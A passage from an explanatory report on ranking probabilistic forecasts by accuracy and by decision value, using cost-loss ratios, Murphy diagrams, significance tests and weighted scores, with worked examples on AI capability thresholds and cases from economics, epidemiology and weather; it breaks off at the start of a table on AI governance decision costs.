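If all three conditions hold, the forecaster with the lower expected loss under one consistent loss function also has the lower expected loss under every other. Patton proves this for means, quantiles and distributions. If any condition fails, the ranking may change.

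The result holds because a forecaster with extra information could always ignore it. Suppose 60 AI models await release and 12 of them can break into company networks. Farid knows only this rate, so he gives every model a 20% chance of being able to break in. Greta also has the results of a safety test. Of the 20 models that failed it, 10 can break in, and of the 40 that passed, 2 can, so she gives 50% to the first group and 5% to the second. Users whose cost-loss ratio θ is between 0.05 and 0.2 would protect against all 60 models on Farid's advice and only the 20 that failed on Greta's. They are right to leave out the other 40, because a 5% risk is below their θ. Users with θ between 0.2 and 0.5 would protect against none on Farid's advice and the same 20 on Greta's, which is better because a 50% risk is above their θ. All other users would do the same on either forecast. Greta's forecast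 is therefore at least as good as Farid's for every θ.

Now suppose Greta's model gives the test too much weight, so she forecasts 70% and 2%. Her Brier score is still better than Farid's, 0.129 against 0.160. But a developer who can pay $3 million per model to prevent a $100 million loss (θ = 0.03) and follows her forecasts would now leave the 40 models rated at 2% unprotected. The result is two misses and ten false alarms, for a total regret of $224 million. Following Farid's forecast leads to 48 false alarms and a total regret of $144 million.

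Estimation error can make the ranking of two models depend on the loss function, even if one of them includes every relevant variable. Patton simulated a quantity that depends on its own values in the previous five months. One forecaster used all five months and another only the latest two, and both estimated their parameters from 36 months of data. The five-month model had the right form but three more parameters to estimate. It performed better under squared error and similar losses, but worse when the loss function gave enough extra weight to errors at high values or to errors at low ones.

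Different private information has the same effect, even if both forecasters use theirs perfectly. In the table below, Hana and Ivan are both perfectly calibrated and forecast the same 100 models, of which 17 are dangerous. Hana has a source that identifies a few very dangerous models, and Ivan has one that identifies half of the 100 as safe.

| | Higher forecasts | Lower forecasts | Brier score | Total regret at θ = 0.05 | Total regret at θ = 0.5 |
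|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 80% for 10 models | 10% for 90 | 0.097 | 4.15 | 5.5 |
| Ivan | 32% for 50 models | 2% for 50 | 0.119 | 2.65 | 8.5 |

Hana is better for users with θ between 0.2 and 0.8, and Ivan is better for those with θ between 0.02 and 0.2. A user with access to both would do at least as well at every θ as a user with only one. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) reports a simulation in which the correct forecast ranked first on both accuracy and value, but the order of two flawed forecasts below it reversed between the two measures.

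### Why AI forecasts fail the conditions

Forecasts of AI fail all three conditions. An AI scientist on the LEAP panel may have seen unpublished test results, while a superforecaster may know more about how often companies miss their announced dates, so neither knows everything the other does. Estimation error is large because the series are short. For example, forecasts that link time horizons to training compute are based on only seven AI systems. Misspecification is also common. The three deepfake models made very different projections from the same incident data, so at least two must be wrong about what those data imply.

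The ranking of forecasts of how incidents divide among types can also depend on the loss. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) gives an example in which one forecast of shares does better on squared error and another does better on the Kullback–Leibler loss, a relative of the logarithmic score. Suppose 60% of incidents turn out to be deepfakes, 38% involve self-driving cars and 2% are attacks on infrastructure. A forecast of 60%, 39.8% and 0.2% has a squared error of 0.0006, and one of 55%, 43% and 2% has a squared error of 0.005. Lower is better on both losses, but the second forecast has a Kullback–Leibler loss of 0.005 and the first has 0.028, because the first put the rare category at a tenth of its actual share. An agency that protects infrastructure would also prefer the second forecast.

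None of this shows how often rankings change in practice. On the four AI milestones in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts did at least as well as the superforecasters at every θ. Most of the evidence on reversals comes from outside AI.

### Forecasts ranked by accuracy and by value

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why firms pay for professional forecasts that seem no more accurate than simple rules. They measured forecasts of US Treasury bill interest rates by trading profits and found "only very weak relationships" between profits and the usual error measures. According to Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, profit was not significantly correlated with root mean squared error, and the less accurate forecasts often earned more. Profit did correlate with how often a forecast got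 the direction of change right. That makes sense for a trader who only decides whether to buy or sell, since the size of the predicted change doesn't affect the trade. *Professional economic forecasts* applies the directional measure to forecasts of gross national product and finds that the professionals beat cheaper alternatives, although conventional error measures had suggested they added little.

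Dorfman and McIntosh ran their own test on hog prices. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, they chose an economic model, a statistical model or a university's experts, based on how each had done over the previous four quarters, and traded one contract on the chosen forecast. Choosing by squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter, choosing by past profit earned $669, and choosing by a measure that also allowed for risk earned up to $911. But profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 to $2,200, so each average over 64 quarters has a standard error of about $260. If the strategies' profits were independent, even the gap between $341 and $911 would be only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be luck.

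Inflation forecasts show how far a loss function has to depart from squared error to change a ranking. Patton compared the median forecasts of professional forecasters and American households over 136 quarters. The professionals did slightly better under squared error, and the households did better only under losses that gave much more weight to errors at high inflation. In one family of losses, the ranking changed when a small error at 6% inflation counted about five times as much as the same error at 2%. Each forecast covers a whole year, so neighbouring forecasts overlap and provide less evidence than 136 independent forecasts would.

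#### Hospital supplies

Gerding and colleagues found larger reversals with their allocation score, which measures how well a forecast would have guided the division of a limited supply. If a health agency sends x_i units to region i, the need there turns out to be y_i, and the total supply is K, the score is

S = Σ max(0, y_i − x_i) − max(0, Σ y_i − K)

The first sum is the unmet need, and the second term is the part of it that no division could have avoided. The agency chooses the x_i so that every region has the same forecast probability of having enough. If one region were more likely to have enough than another, moving a unit from the first to the second would reduce the expected unmet need.

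They applied the score to ten models' forecasts of US COVID-19 hospital admissions on 3 January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave. Each model's forecasts were used to divide 15,000 units among the states and Washington, DC. The actual number of admissions was 19,581. They measured accuracy with the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS. The table shows five of the ten models.

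| Model | Avoidable unmet need | Rank | Weighted interval score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 1 | 133 | 4 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 3 | 91 | 1 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 8 | 102 | 2 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 9 | 129 | 3 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 | 10 | 213 | 10 |

CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which reduced its accuracy, but it was better at predicting which states would need more than others. JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the actual number in many states, but following them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

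The two rankings were much more alike over the 13 weeks than in the single week, with the rank correlation between them rising from about 0.33 to 0.83. USC-SI_kJalpha, the most accurate model on 3 January, was the worst of nine on both measures over the 13 weeks. A reversal in one week is therefore poor evidence about which model to use the next week.

#### Influenza

The influenza comparison by Gerlee and colleagues has a more striking reversal but much less data. The model CU-BMA was second to worst on a version of the logarithmic score but had the best average value score, 0.47. Delphi-Density2 was the most accurate but had an average value score of −0.10, so following it was worse than using the historical rate of severe seasons. Part of the gap arises because the logarithmic score rewards probability placed close to the exact height of the peak, while the value score depends only on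 the probability that the peak exceeds 6.6% of doctor visits.

CU-BMA is the model from the earlier influenza example, in which only one of seven seasons was severe. That was the only season in which a health authority with θ = 0.5 would have acted differently on CU-BMA's forecasts than on the historical rate. If the season had been mild, CU-BMA would have caused a false alarm and done worse than the historical rate. The comparison shows how rankings can differ, but it can't establish that CU-BMA is the better model for such an authority.

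#### Weather

Weather forecasters have far more data than AI forecasters. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compares the European weather centre's conventional system with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model, using forecasts for 2021. At 15 days ahead, the two had similar CRPS values for temperature. The paper then applies both to a hypothetical decision in which farmers choose whether to protect plants from frost. Compared with the conventional system, the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy plants that die only in severe cold, but up to 11% higher for plants that die in milder cold.

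Those figures are the largest differences among many combinations of plants and costs, so a typical farmer would see a smaller difference. Raeth and Ludwig also checked the two systems against different weather records, which may explain part of the difference. Still, which system did better changed fairly steadily with the temperature at which plants die, as one would expect if each system were better in a different part of the temperature range.

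#### Language models as forecasters

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) ranked language models by Brier score on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sport. It also calculated what each model's forecasts would have earned under a rule that bets $1 on every contract, on Yes if the model's probability is above the market price and on No if it is below. The market price therefore serves as θ, and two models earn different amounts on a contract only when the price lies between their forecasts.

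| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |

Every forecaster lost money. Grok-4 was the second most accurate model but lost more than two models with worse Brier scores. If the errors are independent, though, Grok-4's differences from those two models aren't statistically significant in either Brier score or returns. GPT-5's lead over Llama-4-Scout is significant on both measures. Returns are uncertain partly because a $1 bet at a price of 2 cents pays $50 if it wins, so a few long shots can determine the ranking.

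The mix of questions can matter as much as the loss. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on questions about simulated worlds, including games of the strategy game FreeCiv. On events with a true probability of 5% or less, nine models beat a forecast based on how often such events happened in other games. These nine gave the lowest probabilities overall, which made them worse on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. An evaluator who asked mostly about rare events would favour forecasters who always give low probabilities, which is risky for users who need warning of a likely event.

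### Cases where the ranking barely moves

Raeth and Ludwig found only small differences for wind power. A wind farm operator had to promise one of ten levels of output or switch the turbines off, and paid a penalty for any shortfall. They suggest that rankings moved less because this decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds and errors have similar costs throughout. A measure such as the CRPS also covers the whole range, so it resembles the operator's costs more than those of a farmer who cares about one temperature.

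Rankings are also stable when one forecaster is better almost everywhere. Patton compared professional inflation forecasters from a survey and found that number 510 beat number 506 under every loss function he tried, while the ranking of numbers 20 and 506 reversed at a loss function close to squared error. Lee and colleagues used a city-building game to compare models that differed widely in general capability. Over all 3,000 yes/no questions, capability correlated about equally with accuracy on the Brier score (0.82) and on a logarithmic measure (0.80).

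Patton proves that if the outcome and the forecasts are normally distributed, and both forecasters correctly use what they know, their ranking is the same across a large family of loss functions, even if each has information the other lacks. Incident counts that come in bursts aren't normally distributed, so this result doesn't apply to them.

In the comparisons where the ranking did not change, either the decision depended on the same broad range of outcomes as the accuracy score, or one forecaster did better across that range. An incident agency that can hire one investigator at a time resembles the wind farm operator, so the ranked probability score may suit it fairly well. A developer with θ = 0.05 resembles the farmer, because its choice depends only on whether each forecast is above or below 5%.

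### Telling a reversal from noise

Suppose an evaluator compares Hana and Ivan for a user with one θ. On questions where both forecasts are above θ, or both below, the user does the same thing and the scores are equal. If only Hana's forecast leads to action, the difference between her elementary score and Ivan's is

d = θ − y

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Hana does better on these disputed questions if the event happens in more than a share θ of them. Gerlee and colleagues derive the same result for two influenza forecasts that are too high and too low by equal amounts. Under their assumptions the two forecasts have the same expected logarithmic score, but when they lead to different actions, the expected costs differ by L(θ − p), where p is the true probability.

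The usual test of whether such a difference is due to chance comes from the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. The evaluator calculates the difference d between the two forecasters' scores on each of n questions, takes the average d̄, and divides it by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

For independent questions, V is the variance of the differences. If questions close in time or subject tend to have similar differences, the evaluator must add twice the sum of their covariances. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Unlike comparing two separate error margins, pairing the scores question by question removes the difficulty that both forecasters share. Adding a thousand questions on which both forecasts lead to the same action would leave the result almost unchanged.

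An exact calculation is safer when there are only a few disputed questions. In the influenza example at θ = 0.5, CU-BMA and the historical rate led to different decisions in one season. If severe seasons happened in half of such disputes, the two forecasts would be equally good for this user, and CU-BMA would still have had a 50% chance of scoring better in that season.

With enough data, even a bad score can produce statistically significant differences between forecasters. Taggart and colleagues simulated five forecasters whose true order they partly knew. An improper score ranked a habitual pessimist first, ahead of forecasters designed to be better, and the differences were statistically significant.

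Looking only at disputed decisions can also leave out useful evidence. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) tests whether a rival forecast predicted the result of a battery owner's planned trades significantly better than the forecast used to make the plan. If it did, the owner has reason to distrust the plan. But the test leaves out prices in the hours when the battery is idle, although forecasts for those hours helped determine when to trade.

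To claim a reversal, an evaluator has to show that one forecaster is more accurate and the other is more valuable, so both differences need to be statistically significant. Apparent reversals can easily arise by chance. If two forecasters are equally good on both measures, and the errors in the two average differences have a correlation of 0.5, their order will differ between the measures a third of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, it will still differ a fifth of the time.

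### How many AI questions it takes

The number of disputed questions needed for a Diebold–Mariano test depends on how far the event rate p on those questions is from θ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, it is roughly

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (p − θ)²

If a developer has θ = 0.1 and capability thresholds are crossed in 20% of the disputed cases, then m = 7.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 125. If the forecasts lead to different actions on a quarter of all questions, as they did for the experts and superforecasters at θ = 0.05, the evaluator needs about 500 resolved questions.

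That figure assumes the questions are independent, but AI questions often share a benchmark, a company or a set of METR measurements. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 1,850. The persuasion tournament had 38 resolved questions, of which four concerned AI abilities, and the AI Digest survey had three resolved questions on risk levels.

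A large advantage is much easier to detect. If crossings happened in 40% of the disputed cases, about 20 disputed questions would be enough, which means about 80 questions in total before allowing for correlation. If crossings happened in 12%, the comparison would need about 2,000 disputed questions, but choosing the wrong forecaster would then cost the developer little per question.

Telling two forecasters apart can take fewer or more questions with a decision-based score than with the Brier score. Suppose an event happens 20% of the time, and one forecaster always says 20% while another always says 10%. The Brier score needs about 500 independent questions to separate them reliably. A user with θ = 0.11 needs only about 155, because the second forecaster's advice is clearly wrong for her. A user with θ = 0.19 needs about 12,500, because acting and not acting have almost the same expected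 cost for her.

Simulated worlds let evaluators score forecasts without waiting for real questions to resolve. Lee and colleagues replayed most of their scenarios 1,000 times with different random events, which let them estimate the true probability of each outcome and find as many rare events as they needed. Models' scores in the simulations correlated at 0.86 with their results on the Kalshi events and at 0.90 with those on a Metaculus benchmark. But after the researchers accounted for general capability, the remaining correlations were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Such simulations can show whether a forecaster habitually overestimates rare events, but they are weak evidence about who will best forecast the next AI capability threshold.

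## Ranking forecasts when costs are known only within a range

Given a single value of θ, an evaluator can say which forecaster served a user better. Often, though, people agree only that θ, the cost of the precaution as a fraction of the loss it prevents, lies between, say, 5% and 20%. The evaluator can then compare the forecasts at every possible θ, at every θ in the agreed range, or by a weighted average over θ. Each method requires more agreement about costs than the one before, and lets the evaluator rank more pairs of forecasts.

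Suppose Julia and Kofi have each forecast whether AI systems would cross six capability thresholds within a year:

| Threshold | Crossed? | Julia | Kofi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 30% | 5% |
| B | Yes | 40% | 70% |
| C | Yes | 60% | 90% |
| D | No | 40% | 10% |
| E | No | 20% | 10% |
| F | No | 5% | 5% |

### Comparing forecasts at every θ

A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against θ. Ehm and colleagues named it after Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams in the 1970s. The height of a curve is the total of θ for each false alarm and 1 − θ for each miss, divided by the number of forecasts. At θ = 0.15, Julia's forecasts lead to false alarms on D and E, so her average is 0.30/6 = 0.05. Kofi's lead to one miss, on A, so his average is 0.85/6 ≈ 0.14.

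The counts change only when θ passes a stated forecast. The totals in the table have not been divided by six. Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end.

| θ | Julia | Kofi | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 3θ | 3θ | Tie |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 2θ | 1 + θ | Julia |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 2θ | 1 − θ | Julia |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | θ | 1 − θ | Julia |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1 | 1 − θ | Kofi |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2(1 − θ) | 1 − θ | Kofi |
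| 0.6 to 0.7 | 3(1 − θ) | 1 − θ | Kofi |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 3(1 − θ) | 2(1 − θ) | Kofi |
| 0.9 to 1 | 3(1 − θ) | 3(1 − θ) | Tie |

Within each range both totals are straight lines in θ, so their difference is too. If a straight line is at or below zero at both ends of a range, it is at or below zero in between. Ehm and colleagues show that we therefore only need to compare the scores at each stated forecast and just below it, where the curves may jump. Julia and Kofi stated eight different probabilities, so sixteen comparisons cover every θ.

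One forecast dominates another if its curve is never above the other's. It then scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule, because each rule is a weighted sum of elementary scores, so the two can be ranked without specifying θ. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that, in the solar flare comparison, the forecasts of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration dominated those of the Korean agency.

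Julia's and Kofi's curves cross at θ = 0.3, so neither forecaster dominates. Julia's forecasts are better for users with θ between 0.05 and 0.3, mainly because she gave A a 30% chance when Kofi gave it 5%. Kofi's are better for users with θ between 0.3 and 0.9. When curves cross, there are always two proper scores that rank the forecasters differently, and here the two most common ones do. Kofi has the better Brier score (0.171 against 0.202), but Julia has the better logarithmic score (0.569 against 0.620).

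Forecasters' curves often cross. Ehm and colleagues plotted the curves of ten forecasters on 21 world events, using artificial data designed to resemble a real forecasting survey. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. One of the ten had the lowest score over a wide range of θ, but four others were each the sole best at other values. One of those four was best only for θ between 0.02 and 0.04, but a user facing a catastrophic loss could fall within that narrow range.

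A crossing can also show what to fix. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024) compared the Australian weather bureau's official thunderstorm forecasts for tropical waters with the automated forecasts that its meteorologists start from. The official forecasts were as good or better at most values of θ but worse between 0.22 and 0.29, a weakness that a single average score would have hidden. Loveday and colleagues traced it to the meteorologists' habit of capping many forecasts just below 30% to match a separate storm outlook. The cap helped users who act at 30% or more but hurt those who act at slightly lower probabilities.

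#### When to expect dominance

Hana and Ivan were both perfectly calibrated, yet each was better for some users, so neither dominated the other. Krüger and Ziegel (2019) show in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* that one calibrated forecaster dominates another exactly when her forecasts are more spread out, even if each has information the other lacks. For probabilities, "more spread out" means that at every θ, her forecasts exceed θ by at least as much on average as the other forecaster's, where a forecast below θ counts as exceeding it by zero.

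Hana gave 80% to 10 models and 10% to the other 90. Ivan gave 32% to 50 models and 2% to the other 50. Averaged over all 100 models, with the excess counted as zero for forecasts below the threshold, Hana's forecasts exceed 50% by 3 percentage points and Ivan's by 0, but Ivan's exceed 5% by 13.5 points and Hana's by 12. Neither set is more spread out at every θ, so the curves cross. The two forecasters' regret differs by the same amounts, 3 at the 50% threshold and 1.5 at the 5% threshold, in units of L per 100 models.

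A wide spread of forecasts doesn't count in a forecaster's favor unless the forecaster is calibrated, because the spread may be noise. An evaluator can rarely tell from six thresholds, or even forty, whether a forecaster of AI capabilities is calibrated, and so has to look at the curves.

### Agreeing on a range

Suppose a developer can take a $1 million precaution for each threshold. Some of its staff think a crossing without the precaution would cost $5 million, and others think $20 million. They disagree about θ but can agree that it lies between 0.05 and 0.2. Julia's curve is lower throughout that range, so all of them should prefer her forecasts. If the loss is $5 million, her forecasts lead to a total regret of $1 million and Kofi's to $4 million. If it is $20 million, the totals are $2 million and $21 million.

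The check for dominance within the range is the same as before, but covers only the two ends of the range and the stated forecasts between them. A forecaster who dominates within the range scores at least as well on every proper score that ignores users outside it. One such score, which needs no new software, is the Brier score calculated after raising every forecast below 5% to 5% and lowering every forecast above 20% to 20%. Users outside the range then contribute only an amount that depends on the outcomes, not the forecasts. Julia scores 0.334 and Kofi 0.368, the reverse of their order on the ordinary Brier score.

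A range is useful when people disagree about costs or when the evaluator doesn't know the user's costs. A developer that is unsure of its own loss may not need a range. If it considers losses of $5 million and $20 million equally likely, and cares only about average expense, it should use the expected loss of $12.5 million, which makes θ = 0.08.

A wider range settles fewer comparisons. If another staff member argued for θ = 0.35, the range would include the crossing at 0.3, and the ranking would again depend on who was right. The people involved may then want to discuss only whether θ is above or below 0.3, which is easier than agreeing on its exact value.

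Sometimes users care about a few specific values rather than a whole range. The Australian bureau's storm outlook has categories that begin at 9.5% and 29.5%. The official forecasts scored better than the automated ones at the first threshold but worse at the second. Loveday and colleagues point out that if the second category had begun at 35%, the official forecasts would have scored better at both, and the bureau would not have needed to decide which category mattered more.

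### Putting weights on θ

If the curves cross inside the agreed range, the evaluator can still rank the forecasts by giving each θ a weight and averaging. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, call the result a prior-weighted utility metric. With weights w(θ), it is

M = ∫ S̄(θ) w(θ) dθ

where S̄(θ) is the height of the forecaster's Murphy curve. The metric is proper for any choice of non-negative weights that keeps it finite. Schneider and colleagues count as a special case the Brier score with clipped forecasts, which other researchers had proposed for classifiers.

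For yes/no decisions, they suggest weights that follow a Beta(2, 10) distribution:

w(θ) = 110 θ(1 − θ)⁹

The weight peaks at θ = 0.1. The middle 90% lies between about 0.03, where a miss is 29 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.36, where it is 1.7 times as bad. Under these weights Julia scores 0.053 and Kofi 0.129, which is unsurprising because about 89% of the weight falls below the crossing at 0.3.

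Finding the weights that would reverse the ranking may be more informative. Suppose there are only two kinds of user, with θ at 0.1 and 0.5. Over the six thresholds, Julia's total elementary score is 0.7 lower than Kofi's for the first kind and 0.5 higher for the second. She therefore ranks first if users with θ = 0.1 get more than 5/12 (about 42%) of the weight.

Those scores are in units of L. If every user can buy the same $1 million precaution, L is $10 million at θ = 0.1 and $2 million at θ = 0.5. Compared with Kofi's forecasts, Julia's then save $7 million for each user with θ = 0.1 and cost an extra $1 million for each user with θ = 0.5. She ranks first in money terms if more than an eighth of the users have θ = 0.1. An evaluator should therefore say whether the weights count users or money.

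#### The weights hidden in common metrics

Schneider and colleagues also use this idea to examine existing metrics. They call a metric decision-aligned with a family of decisions if some set of weights makes it rank forecasts exactly as the weighted average loss would, including ties. For a metric M, this means that

h(M) = ∫ S̄(θ) w(θ) dθ

for some strictly increasing function h, which may depend on the outcomes but not on the forecasts. For choices between acting and not acting, they find:

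| Metric | Weight on each θ |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 everywhere |
| Logarithmic score | 1/(θ(1 − θ)) |
| Accuracy, the share of events on the right side of 50% | All at θ = 0.5 |
| Expected calibration error | No weights fit |

Expected calibration error is computed by sorting forecasts into bins, such as 10% to 20%, and averaging the gap between each bin's mean forecast and the share of its events that happened. Raising one forecast from 12% to 18% increases this error if the bin's mean was already right and reduces it if the mean was too low. The effect therefore depends on the other forecasts in the bin. A user's loss on one question doesn't depend on the forecasts for other questions, so no set of weights on θ can reproduce the metric.

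None of these metrics suits decisions about which few cases to pick from a large pool. An agency choosing ten models to audit out of a thousand needs only the right ten at the top of its list, but the metrics score the forecasts for all thousand.

Schneider and colleagues call the weights that the Brier score, the logarithmic score and accuracy give to different users "pathological". That seems right for accuracy, which counts only users who find a miss and a false alarm equally bad. It is less clearly right for the logarithmic score. They object that this score gives unlimited weight to users for whom one kind of error is almost harmless compared with the other, but a user deciding whether to take a minor precaution against a catastrophe is close to that extreme, because a false alarm would do far less harm than a miss.

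#### How well the weighted metrics did

Schneider and colleagues trained ten classification models on each of five public datasets, on subjects including bank marketing and heart disease. They ranked the models by each metric and by the utility of the resulting decisions, and repeated the process 100 times with different splits of the data. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Averaging the median results from the five datasets gives:

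| Metric | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 10) weights | 0.71 | 85% |
| Logarithmic score | 0.61 | 81% |
| Brier score | 0.58 | 79% |
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 74% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.39 | 69% |

The test favoured the new metric because Schneider and colleagues drew the costs of the test decisions from the same Beta(2, 10) distribution that the metric uses. Even with this advantage, the metric ranked only about 4 more pairs per hundred correctly than the logarithmic score did.

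They also varied the test costs while keeping the metric fixed. Changing the most common θ from 0.1 to 0.2 made no noticeable difference, and changing it to 0.5 or 0.9 weakened the agreement only slightly. This suggests that roughly correct weights are good enough, at least when the models differ a lot in quality.

Their case studies are a fairer test because the costs came from elsewhere. In one, a wind farm operator had to decide when a forecast was certain enough to justify selling electricity a day ahead. The median τ with the operator's profits was 0.16 for both weighted metrics and −0.16 for the logarithmic score. But the weighted metrics' 90% ranges were −0.16 to 0.38 and −0.11 to 0.42, so they may have been no better than chance. In the credit approval study, where costs varied by customer, the metric for yes/no decisions agreed best with the lender's results.

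#### Who chooses the weights

One objection to using weights is that they bring back the dispute over costs that the evaluator was trying to avoid. People who could not agree on θ are unlikely to agree on a distribution over it, and someone who wants Kofi to win can argue for putting more weight on values above 0.3. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a strategically chosen prior could favour certain models without readers noticing.

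Anyone who uses the Brier score has also chosen weights. The score weights all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally, so half its weight goes to users with θ above 0.5. If nobody in the dispute believes θ could be that high, almost any compromise they might reach would describe their views better than equal weights do.

This reply shows that equal weights aren't neutral, but at least nobody chose them with Julia and Kofi in mind. Other weights can have the same advantage if the evaluator publishes them before the outcomes are known. Schneider and colleagues fixed theirs in advance and advise against tuning them to the data. They also recommend stating the weights, reporting conventional metrics alongside, and repeating the ranking with the peak of the weights moved by half.

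### Guarantees for unknown users

Another line of research aims to produce forecasts that are safe for any user, so that nobody has to specify weights. It offers three main kinds of guarantee:

- **Decision calibration** promises that when users from a given class act on the forecasts, their losses will on average be close to what the forecasts led them to expect. A developer that expects to lose $2 million a year by following the forecasts will lose about that much, even if the individual probabilities are not fully calibrated.
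- **U-calibration** promises that no user will do much worse than if she had followed the best constant forecast, chosen with hindsight.
- **Omniprediction** promises that one set of forecasts, which each user converts into actions by a simple rule, will do nearly as well for every loss function in a class as the best of a set of rival models, even if that rival was picked for the loss function in question.

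*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forecaster who optimises a single score, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee low regret for all users. Regret is the loss beyond that of the best constant forecast. The paper defines U-calibration error as the largest total regret under any bounded scoring rule. Every user's average regret shrinks towards zero if and only if this error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts. The paper's algorithm keeps the error roughly proportional to the square root of the number of forecasts, so a hundred times as many forecasts cut the guaranteed average regret by a factor of ten. This does not require full calibration, and methods that aim for full calibration provably converge more slowly.

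Half of the six thresholds were crossed, so the best constant forecast to use as a benchmark is 50%. On elementary scores alone, Julia does worst against this benchmark at θ = 0.3, where her total is 0.1 higher, and Kofi does worst at θ = 0.05, where his is 0.9 higher. Julia therefore has the better worst case for a user about whom we know nothing. But a user with θ = 0.5 would have done better with Kofi, whose total is 0.5 compared with Julia's 1.

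Schneider and colleagues make a related point about guarantees that hold only within a tolerance. Suppose two forecasts are both guaranteed to give every user an average score no more than 0.02 above some benchmark. For a developer with $20 million at stake, 0.02 is worth $400,000 per decision. One forecast could be better than the other by that amount or more, and both would still meet the guarantee. Such guarantees help people who build forecasting systems for many users, but someone choosing between two systems has to compare their actual scores.

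### Testing for dominance

Julia's curve is lower between 0.05 and 0.2 for six past outcomes, but whether she would do better in future depends on expected scores, which can't be observed directly. A common first step is to plot the difference between the two curves with a 95% confidence band from the Diebold–Mariano test at each θ. Ehm and colleagues did this for two sets of US recession forecasts covering 186 quarters, or about 46 years. Professional forecasters had a lower curve than a statistical model at every θ, but the band excluded zero only at small values of θ, so the data did not establish dominance over the whole range.

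These bands are pointwise, so the 5% error rate applies at each θ separately. An evaluator who searches the whole plot for any place where the band excludes zero has a greater than 5% chance of finding one by luck. Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017) address this in *Murphy Diagrams* with a test they developed for forecasts of large financial losses. To test whether forecast A dominates forecast B, they test at each point on a grid whether B is better, adjust the results for the number of tests, and reject dominance if any result is still significant.

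*Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (Ehm and Krüger, 2017) describes a test that needs no model of how the data arose. Ehm and Krüger take the difference between the two forecasters' elementary scores on each question, reverse its sign at random, add up the differences, and record the largest total at any θ. Repeating this many times shows how large a gap luck alone could produce. The one-sided version, which tests for dominance, relies on an inequality that Ehm and Krüger conjecture but do not prove, though the test performed well in their simulations.

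Over the agreed range, this test gives little evidence that Julia's forecasts are better. The null hypothesis is that Kofi's are at least as good for every θ from 0.05 to 0.2. The largest gap in Julia's favour is 0.95, at θ = 0.05, and all of it comes from threshold A. The random signs leave A unchanged half the time, and the largest gap is then at least 0.95, so the p-value is 0.5. If AI systems had not crossed threshold A, Kofi would have had the lower curve from 0.05 to 0.2.

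Failing to reject dominance does not prove it either. With so few questions, an evaluator could not reject the hypothesis that Julia dominates within the range or the hypothesis that Kofi does. To show that Julia is better throughout the range, the evaluator would need evidence that she beats Kofi at every θ in it. Pointwise tests are enough, with no correction for multiple testing, because the claim requires all of them to pass. Passing them all takes a lot of data.

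### Reporting a split result

When neither forecaster dominates, the evaluator can report where the curves cross, which users each forecaster suits, and how much money is at stake on each side of the crossing. For example, the evaluator could report that Julia did better for users with θ between 0.05 and 0.3, that Kofi did better for those between 0.3 and 0.9, and that Julia's lead comes from a single threshold. With many forecasters, a chart of who scored best at each θ is easier to read than a plot of all their curves.

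If a prize or a contract requires one winner, the evaluator can apply the weights published beforehand and report how much those weights would have to change to reverse the ranking. A ranking that reverses when the share of weight on θ = 0.1 falls from 45% to 40% is close to a tie. Most people who disagree about the costs should accept a ranking that reverses only when that share falls below 10%, provided there are enough questions to rule out luck.

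## Which costs of AI governance decisions can be estimated

An evaluator could rank Julia and Kofi because everyone involved put θ between 0.05 and 0.2. People making real AI decisions can sometimes agree that closely. For other decisions, reasonable estimates of θ differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and comparing forecasts over such a wide range rarely shows which is better.

### From salaries to halted training

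Costs are easiest to estimate when people pay them often and in money. The table lists six decisions in rough order of how well their costs are known, starting with the best known.

| Decision | Cost of acting | Loss from not acting |
|---|---|---|
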